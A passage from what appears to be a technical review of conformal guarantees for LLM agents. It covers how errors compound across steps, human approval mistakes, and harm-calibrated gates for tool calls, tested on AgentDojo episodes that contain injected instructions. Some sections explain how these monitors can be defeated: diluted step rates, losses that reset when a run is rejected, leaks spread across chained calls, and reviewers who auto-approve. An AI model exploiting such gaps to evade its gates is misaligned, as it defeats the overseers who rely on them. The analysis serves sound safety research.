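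When steps are positively dependent, multiplying their success rates underestimates the chance that all of them succeed, provided the rates are right. But an agent's own confidence reports are usually inaccurate. In a companion test, a model answered chains of four unrelated questions. In the one condition with a detectable correlation, overconfidence at the individual steps raised the product of the reports by 47 percentage points, and dependence offset only about five of those points. Even small overconfidence compounds over several steps. Four reports of 95% multiply to 81%, but if the true rate is 80% per step and the steps are independent, the chance of four successes is 41%.

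### Agents that recover

These calculations give the chance that at least one step fails. This is also the chance that the *task* fails only if a single failed step ruins the episode, which Lin and colleagues assume in their proofs. The assumption doesn't hold for an agent that repeats a failed search or replaces a bad plan. The task can then fail less often than any single step, so even the lower limit α no longer applies.

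In the ALFWorld runs, after the first wrong step, the agent returned to its earlier distance from the goal in about 60% of affected episodes with either model. Yet only 10% of those episodes succeeded with Qwen and 8% with Llama. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the step budget, much of which the agent had used undoing the damage. More episodes might have succeeded with a larger budget.

The assumption also fails in the other direction, because an episode can fail without a wrong step. Of the 512 Qwen episodes, 201 contained a wrong step, and about 20 of those succeeded. The overall success rate was 51%, so about 78% of the other 311 episodes succeeded. The remaining 22% or so failed even though no step counted as wrong, because an agent can wander without moving farther from its goal.

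### A two-stage intrusion detector

Li tested how much an engineer gains by measuring the dependence between steps in a two-stage system. A language model first sorts network traffic into five categories, such as normal traffic or a denial-of-service attack, which floods a server with requests. It then picks one of four variants of the attack. Li tested six open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on two datasets, giving 12 combinations. The permitted error was 10% for both stages together, or 5% for each.

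Both prediction sets contained the correct label in 92.7% of cases on average. The correlation between misses at the two stages ranged from −0.04 to 0.78, with a mean of 0.298. Nearly all of this correlation came from RT-IoT2022, where it averaged 0.58. On CIC-IDS-2018, it was close to zero for every model.

Li first measured a mean correlation of 0.78, but this was an artifact of the original design. The second stage's label was just another name for the first stage's category, so the design itself made the two stages fail together. The later figures come from a second stage with its own classification task.

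The remaining correlation seems to come from the traffic rather than the model. On RT-IoT2022, it was 0.513 when one model handled both stages and 0.509 when a different model handled each stage. Shuffling the cases between stages reduced it to 0.006. Some cases are hard for every model, so using a different model for the second stage wouldn't make the failures independent.

For two steps, the chance of a failure is exactly

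P(step 1 fails) + P(step 2 fails) − P(both fail).

Any overlap an engineer can demonstrate therefore lowers the bound. Li did this in two ways. In the first, Li audited both stages on the same labeled cases and counted how often at least one failed. This gave an average upper bound of 8.6%, 13.7% tighter than the 10% from equal division. In the second, Li combined separate bounds for each stage with a bound on their overlap. This gave 9.9%, only 0.6% tighter, because each of the three estimates needs its own safety margin.

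The two audit bounds hold with 95% confidence for the thresholds in use, whereas the 10% bound is an average over calibration sets. The audit bounds also need a lot of data. With audits of about 400 cases on one dataset and 100 on the other, the direct bound was 12.4%, which is worse than the 10% available without an audit. Even with 3,500 and 1,376 cases, it was below 10% in only seven of the 12 combinations. The better of the two methods makes little use of separate step guarantees, since it counts failures of the whole run.

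Li also proves that with three or more steps, measuring how often each pair fails together is not enough to determine the chance of at least one failure. Suppose each of three steps fails half the time and each pair fails together 27% of the time. The chance of at least one failure can then be 73% or 96%, depending on how often all three fail together.

Subtracting the overlap of every pair of steps from the summed failure rates can give a "bound" below the true risk. If three steps always fail together, 10% of the time, the result is 30% − 30% = 0. A valid method subtracts only the overlaps of pairs that link all the steps in a tree, which is T − 1 pairs for T steps. In this example, it gives 30% − 20% = 10%, the true risk.

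Li notes that if engineers can run every stage on the same calibration cases, it is simpler to calibrate on the worst stage of each run, as Kotte did. Li's audits are for stages that come from different suppliers or that record only whether they passed or failed.

Positive correlation between failures lowers the risk when one failure is enough to spoil the run, but raises it when a second stage is supposed to catch the first one's mistakes. Li illustrates this with two steps that each fail 5% of the time. Compared with independent failures, a correlation of 0.298 lowers the chance of at least one failure from 9.8% to 8.3% but raises the chance that both fail from 0.25% to 1.7%. When a second model reviews an agent's actions, the relevant risk is that both fail.

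### The same detector on other traffic

The composition bounds all assume that the error rates promised for each step are correct. Li tested whether those rates hold when the traffic changes by calibrating the first stage on one of two datasets and running it on the other. In all 12 combinations of model and direction, the prediction set missed the correct category in every one of 2,000 test cases. Adding two promised rates of 5% gives a bound of 10% for the episode, which fails if one of the true rates is 100%.

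Two of the models could still classify the new traffic in one direction, giving the correct category the highest probability in 77% to 78% of cases. But the models had been almost certain of the correct answer on familiar traffic, so calibration had set a very high threshold. For Qwen-3 32B in one direction, a category needed a probability of 98.8% to enter the set, and the correct category never got more than 86.6% on the new traffic.

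This failure was easy to notice, even without knowing the correct labels, because between 96% and 100% of the prediction sets were empty. A system that passes empty sets to a person would have sent nearly everything for review. In the worst combination, however, about 4% of the sets were not empty, and these contained only wrong categories.

### An error budget for a run that can stop early

Dividing the permitted error works better when a run can fail in only one of several places. *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) divides the error this way in MiCP, a method for models that search for information over several turns before answering a question. After each turn, the program samples 15 answers and groups those that mean the same thing. If the answers agree closely enough, the run stops. Otherwise the model searches again, for up to three turns.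 The final prediction set contains every answer that was frequent enough in some turn, and after the last turn the program also adds the label "Can't Answer".

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1−α, the set contains the correct answer if any turn would have sampled it, and contains "Can't Answer" if none would. A model that never finds a correct answer and never stops early therefore has 100% coverage. The program adds "Can't Answer" after every full-length run, even when the set also contains a correct answer, so the user can't infer from the label that the model failed.

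The main danger is stopping too soon. MiCP gives each turn t its own error rate αₜ, subject to

Σ uₜαₜ ≤ uα.

Here uₜ is the share of questions still running at turn t whose correct answer has not yet appeared, and u is the share for which it never appears. Suppose α is 10% and the model never finds the answer to 40% of questions. Premature stops may then affect up to 4% of all questions. If u₁ is 60% and u₂ is 50%, rates of 2.5% at the first turn and 5% at the second use up exactly this allowance. Because a run can stop only once, the overall probability of a premature stop is exactly the sum of the probabilities of a premature stop at each turn.

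The published proof has a gap. It separates questions whose correct answer never appears from those whose correct answer appears at some turn. For the second group, the only failure it covers is a correct answer that is too infrequent to enter the set. It doesn't cover runs that stop at turn 1 when the correct answer would have appeared at turn 3.

The paper's own budget can close this gap. The stopping thresholds come from all questions whose correct answer has not appeared so far, including those where it would appear later, so the budget limits all premature stops together to uα. Correct answers that appeared before the stop but were too infrequent add at most (1−u)α, for a total of at most α.

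The proof also treats the shares u and uₜ as exactly known, but they are estimated from only 300 calibration questions. The same questions set both the stopping rule and the frequency threshold for answers, so a new question is not strictly exchangeable with them. Separate calibration batches would fix this.

The stopping rule also changes between calibration and use. During calibration, the thresholds apply to the samples' entropy, which is 0 when all samples agree and 1 when all differ. In use, the run stops when the most common answer's share of the samples reaches the threshold. An entropy of 0.18 means that about 13 of the 15 samples agree, whereas a share of 0.18 requires only three or four to agree. Zhou and colleagues may have used one measure throughout in their code, but the proof doesn't cover the rule they describe.

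In tests of three models on five question datasets, coverage met the target in nearly all cases. The number of turns saved varied by model and dataset. With Qwen3.5-9B, runs averaged 1.8 turns on one dataset and about 2.5 to 2.7 on the others, while GPT-4o-mini never stopped early on Natural Questions. The answer sets were often too large to be useful. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, Qwen's sets held 43 answers on average, though three turns produce only 45 samples.

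### Twenty filtered reports

The same arithmetic applies to an agent that writes several reports during an episode and filters each one for false claims. Suppose each report has a 90% chance of containing no false claims. Over 20 reports, the chance that at least one contains a false claim is between 10% and 100%, and it is 88% if the errors are independent. On average, two of the 20 reports contain a false claim, whether or not the errors are independent.

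If the 10% error allowance is split equally across 20 reports, guaranteeing that all of them are correct with probability 90% requires a 99.5% guarantee for each, which takes at least 199 calibration responses. Current filters are of little use at that level. On mathematical problems, Hittesdorf and colleagues' trained scorer deleted every claim even at a target of 98%, so an agent with only five reports, which would need that target, would meet its guarantee by returning empty reports.

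Errors in the reports of one episode are probably not independent. If the agent relies on an outdated document, the same false claim may appear in many reports. This dependence makes an error-free episode more likely, but a reader of a bad episode sees the same mistake repeatedly and may take the repetition as confirmation.

The 90% guarantee for each report also assumes that its question resembles the calibration questions. An agent that reads its third report before choosing the topic of its fourth may ask something that never came up in calibration. Sequence-level calibration could treat all the reports in an episode as one text and set the cut-off by the false claim with the highest confidence score in any of them. This works if the reports go only to a reader, but if the agent also uses them as input, a stricter filter changes what it writes next, and the calibration episodes no longer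 match the ones in use.

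## Does a correct plan mean a safe outcome?

Calibrating on whole episodes limits how often a planner's prediction sets miss the correct action. Users usually care more about how often the agent does damage, and it can do damage even when every set contains the correct action. The person choosing from the set may pick the wrong option, a robot arm may drop a bowl, or the instruction itself may be dangerous.

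### A bound with three terms

Take any episode and look for the first point at which the agent leaves the correct plan. Either a prediction set lacks the correct action, or the set contains it but the person picks something else, or the agent never leaves the plan at all. Every episode belongs to exactly one of these groups, so

P(harm) ≤ P(a set misses the correct action) + P(the person picks a wrong action) + P(every action is correct, yet harm follows).

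Sequence-level calibration keeps the probability of a miss at or below α, but it doesn't limit how often people answer wrongly or how often correct actions cause damage. Suppose α is 5%, people answer wrongly in 8% of episodes, and 2% of episodes cause damage although every action was correct. The bound on the probability of harm is then 15%, and it would still be 10% if the planner's sets never missed.

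### Misses that harm nobody

The bound counts every miss as harmful. This is often too pessimistic, because an attentive person halts the robot when a miss leaves several wrong options.

The original kitchen test did not show how many of KnowNo's failures were halts, but the rates published in *Introspective Planning* allow an estimate. That paper repeated the test on 200 tasks of the same kinds, again with an 85% target. With GPT-4 Turbo, the sets missed the user's intent in 34 cases. The robot acted alone in 56 cases and was wrong in 21 of them, so it did not act alone in the other 13 misses. With GPT-3.5, the sets also missed in 34 cases, but the robot acted alone in 30 of them, so how much protection the halts give depends heavily on the model.

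Many wrong actions are also harmless, such as fetching a Pepsi instead of a Coke. In a second group of 200 tasks with more hazards, KnowNo's prediction sets left out the intended action in 15.5% of cases, but the robot was about to carry out an unsafe action on its own in only two cases (1%).

Stopping isn't always safe, however. A robot that stops to ask a question while a pan is on a lit stove may cause the fire that the question was meant to prevent.

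### Unsafe options in a covered set

In that test, KnowNo rarely did anything unsafe on its own, partly because it asked for help in 77.5% of cases. When it asks, safety depends on the person, who may be choosing from a list that includes a dangerous action.

*Introspective Planning* measures the unsafe contamination rate, the share of prediction sets that contain a potentially unsafe option. For KnowNo with GPT-4 Turbo, the rate was 7% on the mixed tasks and 64% on a separate collection of safety-critical scenarios, such as choosing a tray for the oven when one tray is plastic. The sets still contained the user's intent in 83% of the safety-critical scenarios. At least 47% of the sets must therefore have contained both the intended action and an unsafe one, and each of these counts as a success for coverage.

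The method the paper is named after is meant to make the model identify such hazards before it scores the options. For each of 400 example tasks, people mark the valid actions, and the model then writes an explanation of why they are valid. For a new task, the program retrieves the explanations for the three most similar examples and adds them to the prompt. The model then reasons about the new task in the same way.

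| Method, mixed tasks with GPT-4 Turbo | Intent in set | Sets with an unsafe option | Sets with an option that doesn't fit the instruction | Questions when the task was clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 7.0% | 51.0% | 51.3% |
| Introspective planning, conformal | 87.5% | 3.0% | 27.5% | 6.4% |
| Introspective planning, direct choice | 96.5% | 0.5% | 5.5% | 0% |

The last row shows the results of asking the model directly to name the valid options. This method did best on every measure but has no guarantee. On the safety-critical scenarios, it reduced unsafe contamination to 6%. The paper gives no figure for the conformal version on those scenarios.

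A similar pattern appears in medical image classification. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal sets with the sets of labels that several experts gave each image. The conformal sets reliably included the true class but often added unlikely classes.

### How well people choose

KnowNo's proof assumes a person who always recognizes the correct option. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) calls such a person an expert verifier and contrasts them with a random guesser, who picks from the set at random. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) includes random picking among the strategies people might plausibly use. In the original kitchen test, the sets that led to a question averaged about 2.8 options. A random guesser would choose correctly from such sets at most 42% of the time, even if every set contained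 the correct option.

Real people fall somewhere in between. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) gave 450 paid participants one of three labeling tasks. They worked alone, with the model's top three answers, or with a conformal set. Those with conformal sets were the most accurate in all three tasks.

Participants still made many mistakes when they matched Reddit comments to one of ten emotions. The sets contained the correct label 91.8% of the time, but participants chose it only 59.1% of the time. In at least 32% of cases, the correct label was in the set and the person chose something else. The model's top answer was right more often, at 67.2%. Participants' accuracy also fell as the sets grew. A robot asks only when several options remain, so it tends to ask the questions that people find harder.

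People answering questions about their own instructions would probably make fewer errors than these participants did. Someone who asked for the plastic bowl knows which bowl they meant, but the participants had to guess how strangers had labeled other strangers' comments. The experiment is more like a supervisor approving an agent's actions on someone else's behalf.

Other experiments suggest ways to reduce mistakes, but with side effects. In a study with 2,751 participants, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, found that people labeled images more accurately when they had to choose from the prediction set than when they could also choose labels outside it. But people restricted to the set can't be right when it omits the correct answer. For a robot, the same restriction would remove the option to halt. Straitouri,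 Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, used conformal risk control to limit how often people fail with a set when they would have succeeded alone, and found that a tighter limit lowers accuracy.

A halt also depends on the person noticing that every option is wrong. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) found that their 600 participants tended to rely too much on the model's predictions, even when its confidence was misleading. Conformal sets helped participants label distorted images unlike those in the model's training data. On ordinary images, the sets were no better than a list of the model's top ten answers, and sometimes worse.

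The most encouraging result for long tasks comes from a game about containing wildfires. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people choose which burning tile to deal with at each step, from a set narrowed down by an AI agent. These players did about 30% better than people playing alone and over 2% better than the agent alone. Each set contained every action whose score fell within a fixed margin of the best one, rather than being built with conformal prediction. The researchers tuned that margin to maximize the final score with real players, so the tuning already accounted for human mistakes.

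### When questions add up

Even a careful person makes enough mistakes to matter over a long episode. If 2% of answers are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 18% over 10 questions and 64% over 50.

A stricter coverage target makes this worse because the robot asks for help more often. The table applies help rates from the CoFineLLM experiments, for a planner with ordinary fine-tuning, to a hypothetical 50-step episode in which the person answers 2% of questions incorrectly.

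| Coverage target | Permitted misses | Questions per episode | Chance of a wrong answer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 15% | 1.9 | 3.7% | 18.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 3.6 | 7.0% | 17.0% |
| 95% | 5% | 6.4 | 12.0% | 17.0% |
| 96% | 4% | 7.2 | 13.5% | 17.5% |

Going from 85% to 95% reduces the permitted misses by ten percentage points, but an increase in wrong answers offsets more than eight of those points. At 96%, the total starts to rise again.

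The table assumes that a person answers the seventh question as carefully as the first. Users of software agents often stop reading the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session. Researchers can't easily distinguish such habits from trust through interviews and surveys. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver.

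Fewer prompts don't necessarily make people more careful. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a design in which users wrote their own rules for what an agent could do. These users saw fewer prompts about actions beyond the task than users of the other designs did, but they approved a larger share of those prompts. Users had themselves approved 133 of the 148 such actions that the agent carried out under these rules.

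Experience may change how people supervise agents, not just make them less attentive. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. The bound counts only answers to questions, so it doesn't account for interruptions, which can rescue an episode after a wrong answer.

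These findings don't show how the 2% in the table would change with the number of questions, so each team has to measure it for its own users. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes tracking whether a reviewer asks for more information when the stakes rise, because a reviewer who no longer does this is probably not reviewing anymore. A more direct test is to mix in questions with known answers and count the reviewer's mistakes.

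### Correct actions that go wrong

The last term covers episodes in which neither the planner nor the person makes a mistake. KnowNo's kitchen robot met its 85% target for plans, with 87% correct, but it completed only 76% of tasks. About one correct plan in eight failed during execution. The drop was similar with Simple Set (from 87% to 75%) and without any help (from 62% to 51%), so it had little to do with how the robot asked questions. On the tabletop, where the arm only had to sort toy food, it completed 37 of 38 correct plans.

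Most of these failures were probably harmless. Dropping a sponge wastes a few seconds, while dropping a glass bowl can injure someone, and the plan may be equally correct in both cases. Ren and colleagues suggest including uncertainty in the robot's vision and movements in the calibration. That would bring the guarantee closer to covering task completion, but it still wouldn't account for how harmful a failure is.

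A software agent's command can be correct and still have unforeseen effects. If a user asks an agent to install a program, running the installation script is the correct next step. As *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out, the approval prompt shows a short, ordinary command, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Even if that code deletes the user's photos, the episode still counts as covered, and the person gave the expected answer.

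### Instructions that are themselves dangerous

Calibration labels usually record what the person giving the instruction wanted. Suppose someone says, "Put the metal bowl in the microwave." If the labeler marks this action as correct, a planner that follows the instruction counts as a success. Asking for help offers no protection either, because the robot would ask the same person who gave the dangerous instruction.

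The safety-critical scenarios in *Introspective Planning* include instructions that would be dangerous to carry out. A labeler can mark refusal, rather than compliance, as the correct action if refusal is among the options. Under the guarantee, the prediction set will then usually contain the refusal, but it may also contain the dangerous action.

More recent tests of when a planner should refuse mostly concern problems other than physical danger. The TRUST-NAV benchmark, which Sobczak and colleagues built for their navigation planner, has 206 instructions, of which 41 are ambiguous, 40 mention things that don't exist, and 30 contradict the map, for example by placing a refrigerator in a bedroom. With GPT-5.4-mini, checking for these risks before planning made the system much better at spotting ambiguity and rejecting contradictions. But the researchers designed the benchmark around misunderstandings.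 The metal bowl exists, there is only one of it, and the microwave is in the kitchen, so a planner could pass every TRUST-NAV test and still start the fire. For physical danger, they cite SafeAgentBench, a benchmark on which robot planners still often accept unsafe commands.

### True warnings that a filter removes

Filtered text can also do harm while meeting its guarantee. Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks about ibuprofen, and the model's answer makes three true claims:

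- Ibuprofen relieves headaches (confidence 0.95).
- The usual adult dose is 200 to 400 mg (0.90).
- Taking it with warfarin can cause serious bleeding (0.60).

A filter with a cut-off of 0.80 deletes the warning. Both remaining claims are true, so the answer counts as a success under conformal factuality, and the patient may take the ibuprofen. A warning could easily get a low score if the score depends on how often a claim appears across repeated answers, because a model may mention a drug interaction in only some of them.

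Deleting a claim can never make a correct text incorrect, so the guarantee can't detect omissions, however well the engineer labels the calibration set.

An engineer could mark the warnings that an answer must keep and set a separate limit on how often the filter deletes one. A higher cut-off removes more false claims but also more warnings, so it may be impossible to meet both limits. For example, no cut-off works if factuality requires at least 0.80 and keeping the warnings requires at most 0.50. The engineer then needs a better confidence score, or a rule that passes such questions to a pharmacist.

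### The case for bounding one failure

A defender of conformal methods can accept all of this and still find the guarantee useful. No single method covers every way an agent can cause harm, and reliably limiting one source of harm shows where the remaining risk lies. In the kitchen test, 24% of tasks failed. An engineer can't tell from that figure alone whether to improve the planner or the arm. Planning accounted for 13 of those percentage points and execution for 11, so even a perfect planner would complete only about 87% of tasks with the same arm.

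A conformal guarantee can also cover a failure closer to harm than a missed action. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), people watched a robot's runs and stopped each one as soon as it looked unsafe. A program then sounds an alarm whenever the robot gets close to a state like the ones where people had stopped it. The permitted error rate α limits the share of unsafe runs in which the alarm fails to sound, and the method can work with as few as 25 recorded unsafe moments. It makes no assumption about which action was correct or what the user wanted. But the guarantee doesn't cover dangers the observers overlooked.

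This defense works only if someone measures the other terms under the conditions in which the agent will run. Ren and colleagues assumed accurate help in their experiments, so their results can't be used to estimate the term for human error. That term also changes with α, as the table of questions shows, so it has to be measured again whenever the target changes. A team that tests its supervisors on ten questions a day doesn't know what their error rate will be when the deployed agent asks two hundred.

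## Can harm be calibrated for the whole episode?

Adding up the errors of the planner, the person and the execution gives only an upper bound on harm, and requires measuring each error. An engineer can also calibrate on harm directly, using records of which past episodes did damage. In 2026, researchers published several such methods for agents that use tools, none of which needs a label for the correct action at each step. The methods differ in what counts as harm and in how stopping the agent affects the count, and the value of the guarantee depends largely on these choices.

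### Replaying logged episodes

Yu and colleagues call their basic method Conformal Agent Risk Budget (CARB). It uses the kind of gate described earlier, which stops a run at the first proposed action whose risk score exceeds a threshold λ. Here the actions are tool calls, a fixed formula computes the scores, and a person or a sandbox takes over after the stop. The loss is 1 if any event on the harm ledger occurred before the stop, and 0 otherwise.

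To choose λ, the researchers run the agent without a gate and keep the logs. For each of 102 thresholds, a program checks every logged episode for ledger events caused before the first call the gate would have blocked. The risk-control rule then picks the largest threshold that fits the budget α. With 492 calibration episodes and α = 5%, at most 23 may contain a ledger event before the stop. If the episodes are exchangeable, a new one then has at most a 5% chance of containing such an event, averaged over calibration sets.

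Liu and colleagues had to rerun every robot task at every threshold, because an expert's help changes what the robot sees next. CARB's gate changes nothing until it stops the agent, so up to that point a gated run would be identical to the logged one. This is no longer true if the gate warns the agent, edits its prompt or lets it try again, so an engineer who wants such a gate needs logs of episodes in which the gate was already doing those things.

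Harm done before the gate stops an episode still counts toward that episode's loss. Suppose an agent pays a forged invoice at step 4, and the gate stops it at step 9, just before it would email the customer list to a stranger. The stop prevents the second harm, but the episode's loss is still 1 because of the payment. If stopping reset the loss to 0, a threshold loose enough to allow the payment would look safe as long as the gate stopped the agent later.

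### A certificate, a note and an email

In the leak described earlier, a private field passes from a certificate to a note and then to an outgoing email, and each call may look harmless on its own. The ledger covers the whole run, so it records a privacy event when the email is sent.

The ledger evaluates the episode only after it ends. The gate can block the email in time only if its score reflects the earlier read. G-CARB, the extended version, selects which earlier records go into the score. A program links an earlier record to a later call if they share an identifier, if the later call names the earlier output as its input, or if distinctive text from the earlier result reappears word for word. When the agent proposes to send something outside and a chain of links leads back to a private record, the score uses the records on that chain. Otherwise, it uses the proposed call and any records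 that lead to it.

The score is a sum of fixed weights, capped at 1. The table applies the published weights to the leak and to a harmless email. In the harmless case, the agent has read the certificate for some other purpose and is now sending a public document.

| Feature | Leak | Harmless email, scored on the whole history | Harmless email, scored on linked records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base value | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
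| Goes outside the system | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Is a message | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Is a risky type of call | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Private record in the evidence | 0.10 | 0.10 | – |
| Private record linked to this email | 0.52 | – | – |
| Private record present but not linked | – | 0.16 | – |
| Score | 1 (capped) | 0.75 | 0.49 |

A score based on the proposed email alone would be 0.49 in both cases, so the gate would have to treat the two emails alike. Yu and colleagues prove that if a share p of such lookalike emails are leaks, a budget of α forces the gate to stop the harmless ones with probability at least 1 − α/p. With p = 20% and α = 5%, the gate must stop at least three quarters of the harmless emails.

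Using the whole history also has a drawback, because it can lead the gate to stop harmless actions. In the tests described next, the median threshold for one agent at a 5% budget was 0.58 with linked records and 0.84 with the whole history. With either method, the gate stops the leak and lets the harmless email through. But the whole-history score rises by another 0.14 if, at any point in the episode, the agent has come across injected text, meaning instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or message. The harmless email then scores 0.89, which is above the 0.84 threshold, so the gate stops it.

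### Harmful steps and harmful episodes in AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark in which an agent carries out a user's task while some of the tool responses contain injected instructions. Yu and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B without a gate and logged 984 episodes for each model. They then randomly split each model's episodes into calibration and test halves 200 times. Their ledger had five types of event: private data leaving the system, financial actions, irreversible actions, social actions and security events.

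For comparison, they also calibrated a gate on the harmful-step rate. An episode's rate is zero if it has no ledger event, and otherwise one divided by the number of executed actions. This rate falls as the agent takes more harmless actions, so for each threshold they used the highest rate reached at that threshold or any stricter one.

The last three columns below show results for a ledger-calibrated gate. Its score used randomly selected earlier records, the same number that G-CARB would have used. G-CARB's own results were nearly the same.

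| Model | Budget | Harmful episodes, no gate | Harmful episodes, step-rate calibration | Harmful episodes, ledger calibration | Episodes stopped | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 5% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 3.5% | 51.5% | 16.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 10% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 7.7% | 33.2% | 26.1% |
| Qwen3 | 5% | 22.5% | 15.4% | 4.1% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 | 10% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 8.5% | 53.5% | 10.7% |

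The step-rate gate met its own target every time, with rates between 2.7% and 4.4%, but in three of the four settings it did not reduce the share of harmful episodes. For Qwen2.5, the step rate was 2.7% and 13.3% of episodes were harmful, so the harmful episodes had an average rate of about 20%, equivalent to one harmful action in five. A single harmful action adds less to the rate in a longer episode, so an agent that did harm once in every episode would still meet a 5% target if each episode had at least 20 actions.

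Some of the difference could arise because the step-rate gate scored only the current call, while the other gates also used earlier records. The dilution follows from arithmetic and doesn't depend on the experiment.

Ledger calibration kept average harm below the budget in every setting, but random splits of one collection make the episodes exchangeable by design, so the theorem practically ensures this result for any correct implementation. The test is more informative about how much the guarantee restricts the agent. At a 5% budget, the gate stopped Qwen3 in nearly every episode. The published weights help explain this, since they give any external, financial or irreversible call a score of at least 0.36 even with no suspicious history, while G-CARB's median threshold for this setting was 0.25.

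Qwen2.5 completed 43.6% of its tasks without a gate and 16.8% with the 5% budget. The gate stopped 51.5% of its episodes, but only 13.3% of all episodes would have contained a ledger event. The gate therefore stopped at least 38% of all episodes when they would have done no recorded harm.

The graph added little on this benchmark. Compared with scoring the whole history, G-CARB raised the share of completed tasks by 10 percentage points for Qwen2.5 at the 5% budget and by 8 points for Qwen3 at the 10% budget, but random selection did about as well. Any shorter history contains fewer unrelated private or injected records that raise the score.

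The choice of records did matter in episodes the researchers constructed for the purpose. Every gate stopped all 80 leaks. Of the 240 harmless lookalikes, G-CARB stopped none, the whole-history gate stopped a third, and random selection stopped two thirds. It is an open question whether real agents produce many such lookalikes.

### Failures that count only if accepted

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, also treat a whole run as one case, but their loss is different. Their method is for agents that look up documents, call tools and then give an answer. Each step j gets a risk score Sⱼ, and the score for the run is

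S = 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂) … (1 − S_T),

which is high if any single step looks bad or if many look slightly bad. The system accepts the run if S is at most λ. Otherwise it intervenes, for example by searching again, declining to answer or passing the case to a person. The loss is 1 if the run failed *and* the system accepted it. Risk control then keeps the expected loss at or below α.

Scoring the whole run catches failures that scoring only the final answer misses. In one test, Opoku and Banahene had an agent answer questions from retrieved paragraphs, and made retrieval harder after calibration. They counted a run as failed if the retrieved paragraph didn't support the answer. With an 8% target, a gate that scored only the final answer accepted failed runs in 31.7% of cases. A gate that scored the whole run accepted almost none, though it intervened in 69% of cases. In *From Debate to Decision*,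 Wang, Xie and colleagues similarly calibrate the combined output of several debating models instead of each model's output, but they calibrate for coverage of the right answer rather than for failures.

The guarantee doesn't limit the failure rate among accepted runs, which is what someone relying on an accepted answer would want to know. That rate is

P(failed | accepted) = P(failed and accepted) / P(accepted),

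so the bound on it is α divided by the share of runs accepted. Take an agent that fails half the time, and a system that ignores the scores and intervenes in 84% of runs at random. It accepts failed runs in 0.16 × 0.5 = 8% of cases. It meets the 8% target even though half of the answers it accepts are wrong.

ToolChain-CRC did much better than this in its tests. In one simulation, it intervened in 85.2% of runs overall, and after conditions worsened, 0.3% of runs were accepted but failed. If it intervened at the same rate in that later phase, about 2% of the runs it accepted failed, while the 8% target alone would have allowed 54%.

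The loss is also zero whenever the system intervenes, whatever the agent did before. This is reasonable for an agent that only reads and answers, because a withheld answer misleads nobody. But if the agent with the forged invoice pays at step 4 and the system rejects the run at step 9, the loss is still zero. Under CARB, the same run would have a loss of 1. An engineer could reduce ToolChain-CRC's loss to zero by rejecting every run at the end, after all the payments and emails had gone out.

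Some interventions, such as searching again or calling another tool after a bad score, let the agent continue along a path that the calibration runs may not include. The theorem doesn't cover what happens on that path.

### Budgets for single actions and arguments

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies risk control to each action of an agent that operates a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. A trained model called the Guardian scores the risk of the proposed action on the current screen. If the score is above the threshold, a second model decides whether to ask the user, have the agent reconsider, or abort. The loss is 1 if an action is harmful and the agent executes it.

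CORA's formula limits the average harm over all proposed actions, including those the system blocked, as in ToolChain-CRC. This guarantee is weaker than the one Feng and colleagues describe, in which a user who sets α to 1% ensures that on average at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. If CORA lets only a fifth of the proposed actions through, an α of 1% allows 5% of the executed ones to be harmful. Even if the true rate is 1% per proposed action, harm can occur in up to 40% of episodes with 40 proposals each.

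The labels draw on less information than a ledger. Annotators saw the user's goal, the current screen and the proposed action, but not what followed. This keeps hindsight out of the training data and works well when a single tap on "Send" or "Allow" causes the harm. But in the certificate example, the email screen shows the note and may not reveal that the text came from a private file.

CORA did not lower the harm rate in tests on 150 phone tasks designed to invite harm. The rate was 4.4% with CORA and 3.6% with AutoGLM, a phone agent running without a safeguard. CORA was much better at intervening correctly on the task as a whole, with a success rate of 80% against 44%. Its rate of needless intervention was 0.4% on ordinary tasks and 19% on the harmful set. Feng and colleagues leave stricter guarantees for long runs to future work.

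A budget can also be too coarse within one action. A payment call has an account number and an amount, and an email call has a recipient and a body. Text from a web page may properly influence the body of an email, but it should never set the recipient. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) shows how averaging over all arguments hides violations in the dangerous ones. If a role, such as "recipient or account", makes up a share p of all arguments, a limit of α on the overall violation rate allows a rate of up to α/p in that role. In the paper's data, such target arguments made up about 12% of the total, so a 1% budget allowed violations in up to about 8% of them. In one test with a 10% budget, the overall violation rate was 2.9%, even though every attacked target argument got through.

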